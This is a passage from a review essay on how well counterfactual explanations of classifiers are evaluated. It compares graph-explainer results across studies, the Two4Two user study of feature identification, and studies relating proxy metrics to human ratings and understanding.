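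Villia and colleagues also ran CF-GNNExplainer on the two node datasets that both earlier studies had used. The three sets of results have little in common:

| Study | BA-Shapes: flip rate | Edges deleted | Score on the structure | Tree-Cycles: flip rate | Edges deleted | Score on the structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucic and colleagues | 0.61 | 2.4 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 2.1 | 0.94 |
| Tan and colleagues | 0.75 | 5.8 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 3.4 | 0.87 |
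| Villia and colleagues | 1.00 | 1.1 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 1.0 | 0.59 |

The three studies scored the structure by accuracy, precision and motif proximity respectively, so some difference is expected. But the most lenient measure gave the lowest scores, and differences in scoring can't explain why Tree-Cycles was the easier dataset to flip in the first two studies and the harder one in the third. Each team trained its own networks, and the method probably behaves differently on each set.

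Checks for unnecessary edits have similar problems. Villia and colleagues apply every subset of the edits and count how many leave the prediction unchanged. On Tree-Cycles, CF-GNNExplainer always deleted one edge and scored only 0.50, even though a single deletion that flips the prediction can't include an unnecessary edit. The score would be 0.50 if the count included both the empty subset, which changes nothing, and the full one, which flips the prediction. D4Explainer averaged 1.3 edits on the same dataset, and its score of 0.90 can't have come from the same count.

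*Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026), which introduces the method XPlore, also shows the limits of deletion. On two of its datasets, CF² and CF-GNNExplainer each flipped about 50% of the graphs, while XPlore flipped all of them. One would expect the 50% rate if half the graphs lacked the structure, since deletion can break a structure but can't create one. On one of the two datasets, XPlore made far larger changes than CF², scoring 2.71 against 0.49 on a measure where lower is better.

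## Two4Two: whether people find the relevant features

A person can misunderstand a classifier even when a counterfactual changes exactly the right features. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested for this by showing people explanations of an image classifier and asking which features it used. They had generated the images and measured what the classifier responded to, so they could mark each answer right or wrong.

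### Abstract animals with planted biases

Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021) built the Two4Two image generator because people bring their own knowledge to photographs. In an earlier study that used everyday pictures, some participants started reasoning about specific horse-riding equipment. Nobody has prior knowledge of Two4Two's two animals, Peeky and Stretchy. Each has a spine of four blocks and four more blocks for legs. One pair of legs is always extended, and the other sits further in on a Peeky than on a Stretchy.

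The legs' position ranges from 0 to 1. Peekies have values up to 0.52 and Stretchies from 0.48, so between 0.48 and 0.52 the legs' position does not indicate the class. The generator also controls the animal's colour (red to blue), the shape of its blocks (cubes to spheres), the background colour, the animal's place in the image, and its posture (how it bends and rotates).

Sixt and colleagues planted two biases, one in colour and one in block shape. In the ambiguous range, Stretchies were more likely to be red and Peekies blue, which gave the classifier a reason to use colour. Outside that range, colour gradually became unrelated to the class. Block shape was biased only outside the ambiguous range, where Peekies had mostly cubic blocks and Stretchies mostly round ones. Within the range it was random, so it gave the classifier no information beyond what it could get from the legs. Background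 and posture were unrelated to the class.

The researchers tested which attributes the trained classifier used by changing one attribute at a time and recording the change in the classifier's score. The score is positive for one animal and negative for the other. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in these score changes that a straight-line relationship with the attribute explains.

| Attribute | Predictions flipped | Median change in score | $R^2$ | Counted as relevant |
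|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs' position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.93 | yes |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.75 | yes |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.31 | yes |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.01 | no |
| Bending | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.00 | no |
| Rotation (yaw) | 3.5% | 0.67 | 0.00 | no |

Changing block shape flips hardly more predictions than bending does, and bending moves the score slightly more. Unlike bending, though, a change of shape tends to move the score in a predictable direction. It is therefore reasonable to count shape as relevant and bending as irrelevant, but a participant who said that posture mattered wasn't entirely wrong.

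### Three explanations of one classifier

All participants judged the same classifier, an invertible network with an accuracy of 96.7%. Each saw a grid of 50 images, in ten rows of five, which came from one of three methods:

- The baseline showed ordinary images, sorted into five columns by the classifier's score, from "very certain" Peeky through "unsure" to "very certain" Stretchy.
- The counterfactual grid had the same columns, but each row showed a single image altered step by step to reach each score.
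- The concept grid showed images with highlighted regions. Each region marked where a pattern that an algorithm had found in the network's internal values was present.

The researchers made the counterfactuals by running the network backwards, as in ECINN, but they moved the latent vector along the classifier's weights, $w$, instead of along the difference between class averages. Adding $\alpha w$ changes the classifier's score by exactly $\alpha\,w^\top w$, so they could choose $\alpha$ to give each column the score they wanted.

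The researchers recruited 240 people through Prolific, an online panel, and randomly assigned 80 to each method. Participants had to be fluent in English and hold an academic degree. They watched three short tutorial videos and took comprehension tests, and the researchers replaced anyone who failed a test twice. Each correct answer earned a bonus of £0.40.

Participants chose whether each of five attributes was "relevant" or "irrelevant" "for the system" and justified each choice in writing. The attributes were the legs' position, the animal's colour, the background, the block shape, and rotation or bending. Sixt and colleagues had registered the right answers before collecting data, with legs, colour and shape relevant and the other two irrelevant. Guessing would score 50% on average, and answering "relevant" every time would score 60%.

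### Results for each attribute

A preliminary study with 50 people tested only the baseline, to check that it left room for improvement. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in both studies, after the researchers excluded people whose written answers suggested carelessness or a serious misunderstanding.

| Explanation | People | Overall | Legs | Colour | Background | Shape | Posture |
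|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, preliminary study | 43 | 73.4 | 86.0 | 48.8 | 86.0 | 74.4 | 72.1 |
| Baseline | 71 | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 95.8 | 93.0 | 70.4 |
| Counterfactuals | 62 | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 79.0 | 90.3 | 71.0 |
| Concepts | 59 | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 | 32.2 |

Counterfactuals had no significant advantage over the baseline overall (p = 0.44). They helped people recognise that the legs and colour mattered, but also led more people to believe wrongly that the background did. These three differences were significant after correction for multiple tests, though Sixt and colleagues had not planned the comparisons in advance.

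We can score the same answers by precision and recall, treating the attributes people called relevant as the changed set. Recall was 91% with counterfactuals and 79% with the baseline, while pooled precision was 85% and 88%, respectively. So the counterfactuals mainly helped people find more of the relevant attributes.

In their written answers, 21 of the participants who saw counterfactuals mentioned a change in the background, and 12 of them wrongly took it as a sign that the background was relevant. The background did change slightly. Sixt and colleagues trained a separate network to read the attributes off an image and used it to measure how much each one changed along a row. On average, the legs changed by 0.66, shape by 0.62, colour by 0.44 and the background by 0.045. With a threshold of 0.05, like the one in the earlier worked example, the background wouldn't count as changed. A threshold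 that suits a program may therefore hide changes that people notice, especially in a region that covers much of the image.

With the baseline, participants found it hard to identify colour as relevant because it was only loosely related to the class. Many expected a relevant feature to separate the two kinds of animal completely, so they rejected colour when they saw blue animals of both kinds. Participants who thought of colour as making one kind more likely did better.

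The concept group did worse than chance on every attribute, and 81% of its participants called the background relevant. Highlighting a region can't show whether the colour or the shape of the blocks matters, since both occupy the same pixels. One participant complained that every image had at least the whole animal highlighted.

### What the baseline implies

People reached 81% with the baseline, which needs only a classifier and some images, not an explanation method. High precision on known features is therefore not enough to show that a counterfactual method is worth using. People also have to learn something from it that they wouldn't learn from looking at predictions. Here they did for colour, the attribute they most often missed with the baseline, but they also raised more false alarms.

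I would not read much into the overall difference of 3.7 points. People who saw the baseline scored 7.4 points higher in the main study than in the preliminary one, with a gap of almost 19 points for block shape. The researchers also excluded 18 of the 80 people who saw counterfactuals, but only 9 of the 80 who saw the baseline. If counterfactuals confused some people enough to make their written answers look like misunderstandings, excluding those people would have raised the counterfactual group's score.

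Without known features, the researchers would have had to ask participants for their opinion of the explanation or the classifier. In pilot studies, they had asked whether the classifier was fit for use, and people said yes even when they knew it was biased.

### Metrics and ratings on three tabular datasets

Most studies with people ask for opinions. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025), for example, 206 people rated 30 counterfactual scenarios for qualities such as satisfaction, trust and feasibility. Such ratings can show whether proxy metrics measure what people like, but not whether anyone understood the classifier.

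Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, ran this test on 85 counterfactuals from the prototype-guided method. Thirty concerned whether a mushroom is poisonous, 30 a person's obesity level and 25 heart disease. All 85 changed the classifier's prediction to the target class. After one exclusion, 167 people had each rated 12 counterfactuals, so each counterfactual had about 24 sets of ratings. Participants said whether the predicted class seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The combined score was the average of their answers, which ran from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no").

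The researchers compared these ratings with seven metrics. Four were versions of familiar proxies: the number of features changed, the distance from the input, the distance from the nearest training examples, and an oracle score. The other three were:

- diversity, which is high when the changed features are statistically independent of each other
- the trust score, which is the distance to the nearest other class divided by the distance to the predicted class
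- completeness, which is the share of the importance of the five most important features, as estimated by SHAP, that belongs to features the counterfactual changed

Completeness is close to a weighted recall against the model ground truth, except that SHAP has to estimate which features the classifier uses.

Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with the combined score, at 0.31, or about 9% of the variation. The other six correlations were all below 0.1 in size. Some correlations were much stronger within single datasets. For mushrooms, the number of changes, diversity and both distances correlated negatively with several of the ratings (−0.38 to −0.64). For obesity, diversity, the trust score and completeness correlated positively (0.37 to 0.52). For heart disease, no correlation was significant.

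Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms, and more comprehensive explanations for obesity. This conclusion follows only if they reversed the rating scale before computing the correlations, which they don't mention doing. On the scale as described, a low number is a good rating, so a negative correlation would mean that people preferred more changes. The main finding doesn't depend on this, because the correlation between diversity and ratings has opposite signs for mushrooms and obesity either way.

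They also tried to predict the ratings from all 127 combinations of the seven metrics, using five kinds of statistical model. They tested each model on counterfactuals it had not been fitted to. An $R^2$ below zero means that the model did worse than predicting the average rating every time. The mean $R^2$ was −1.25 for linear regression and −0.47 for random forests, the best of the five. The paper's detailed example is satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations. The best random forest for that rating used three metrics and reached 0.33, and adding more metrics lowered the best result.

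One reason is that the metrics overlap. Changing more features usually also increases the distance from the input, so a second metric may add little to the first. The other reason is the small sample. With 25 counterfactuals and five-fold testing, each model learned from only 20. With seven metrics, it could easily fit chance patterns in those 20 that didn't recur in the other five, which partly explains the poor predictions. Liedeker and colleagues calculate that they had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was at least 0.5, so the study may have missed moderate relationships.

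### A good rating and a right answer

Even a metric that predicted ratings perfectly might not identify explanations that people learn from. In *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022), people who saw rule-based explanations reported a better understanding of a system than people who saw none, but they predicted its behaviour no more accurately and tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) concludes that researchers shouldn't rely on subjective measures without objective ones, though its participants had no expertise in machine learning or in the task.

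In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) measured ratings, performance and knowledge of the relevant features in one experiment. Players of an online game fed imaginary aliens a mixture of five plants, three of which affected how fast the pack grew. After every two rounds, players saw a counterfactual showing what they should have chosen. One group saw the closest successful choice, and the other saw a successful choice from the training data, which the researchers considered more plausible.

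Among the 74 players analyzed, those who saw the closest counterfactuals ended with larger packs than the other group, though both groups rated the explanations about equally. The better players were no better at identifying which plants mattered. They classified 2.85 of the five correctly, compared with 3.21 in the other group and 2.5 expected from guessing. The difference between the groups wasn't significant, but the result shows that people can do well with counterfactuals without being able to name the relevant features.

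People may even rate the wrong explanation higher, for the same reason that a faithful counterfactual can look like a failure in a figure. If a mushroom classifier relied on a feature unrelated to poison, people would probably still prefer a counterfactual that changed the smell.

### Measuring precision and understanding together

To link the two lines of work, researchers would have to compute precision over the changed features and test people's understanding on the same counterfactuals. Sixt and colleagues came close by measuring both the changes in each attribute and people's answers. But all their counterfactuals came from one method and one classifier, so they couldn't compare people who saw high-precision counterfactuals with people who saw low-precision ones.

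*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison for heatmaps. Its 200 participants saw curves in which a small peak or valley determined the class, with highlighting that was supposed to mark it. The researchers shifted the highlighting to cover 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the right region. The highlighting's length stayed the same, so each percentage is both its precision and its recall. After 20 practice trials, participants predicted how a simulated classifier would label 20 new curves.

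| Overlap | Correct predictions | Named the right pattern | Said they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 | – |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 | 37% |

At 55% overlap, people predicted barely better than chance, yet more than a third said they understood how the AI worked. Accuracy fell as overlap dropped from 85% to 70%, but showed no detectable decline below that, so improving precision may help a lot in one range and not at all in another. Even with perfect highlighting, many participants' predictions were close to chance.

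Baer and colleagues suggest adapting the design to counterfactuals, and Two4Two would suit this. The generator could render counterfactuals that change the legs, colour and shape (precision 1), those three and the background (precision 3/4), or all five attributes in the questionnaire (precision 3/5). Recall would be 1 throughout. A different group would see each version, answer the same five questions and rate the explanations, and the researchers would compute the usual proxy metrics for the same images. They should also vary the size of the irrelevant change, because a small shift in the background misled people in the original study.

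Such an experiment would need more people than the earlier ones had. Baer and colleagues had about 50 at each level and could not tell whether the 6.5-point difference between 100% and 85% overlap was real. With the same spread of scores, an experiment would need about 125 people per level to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.
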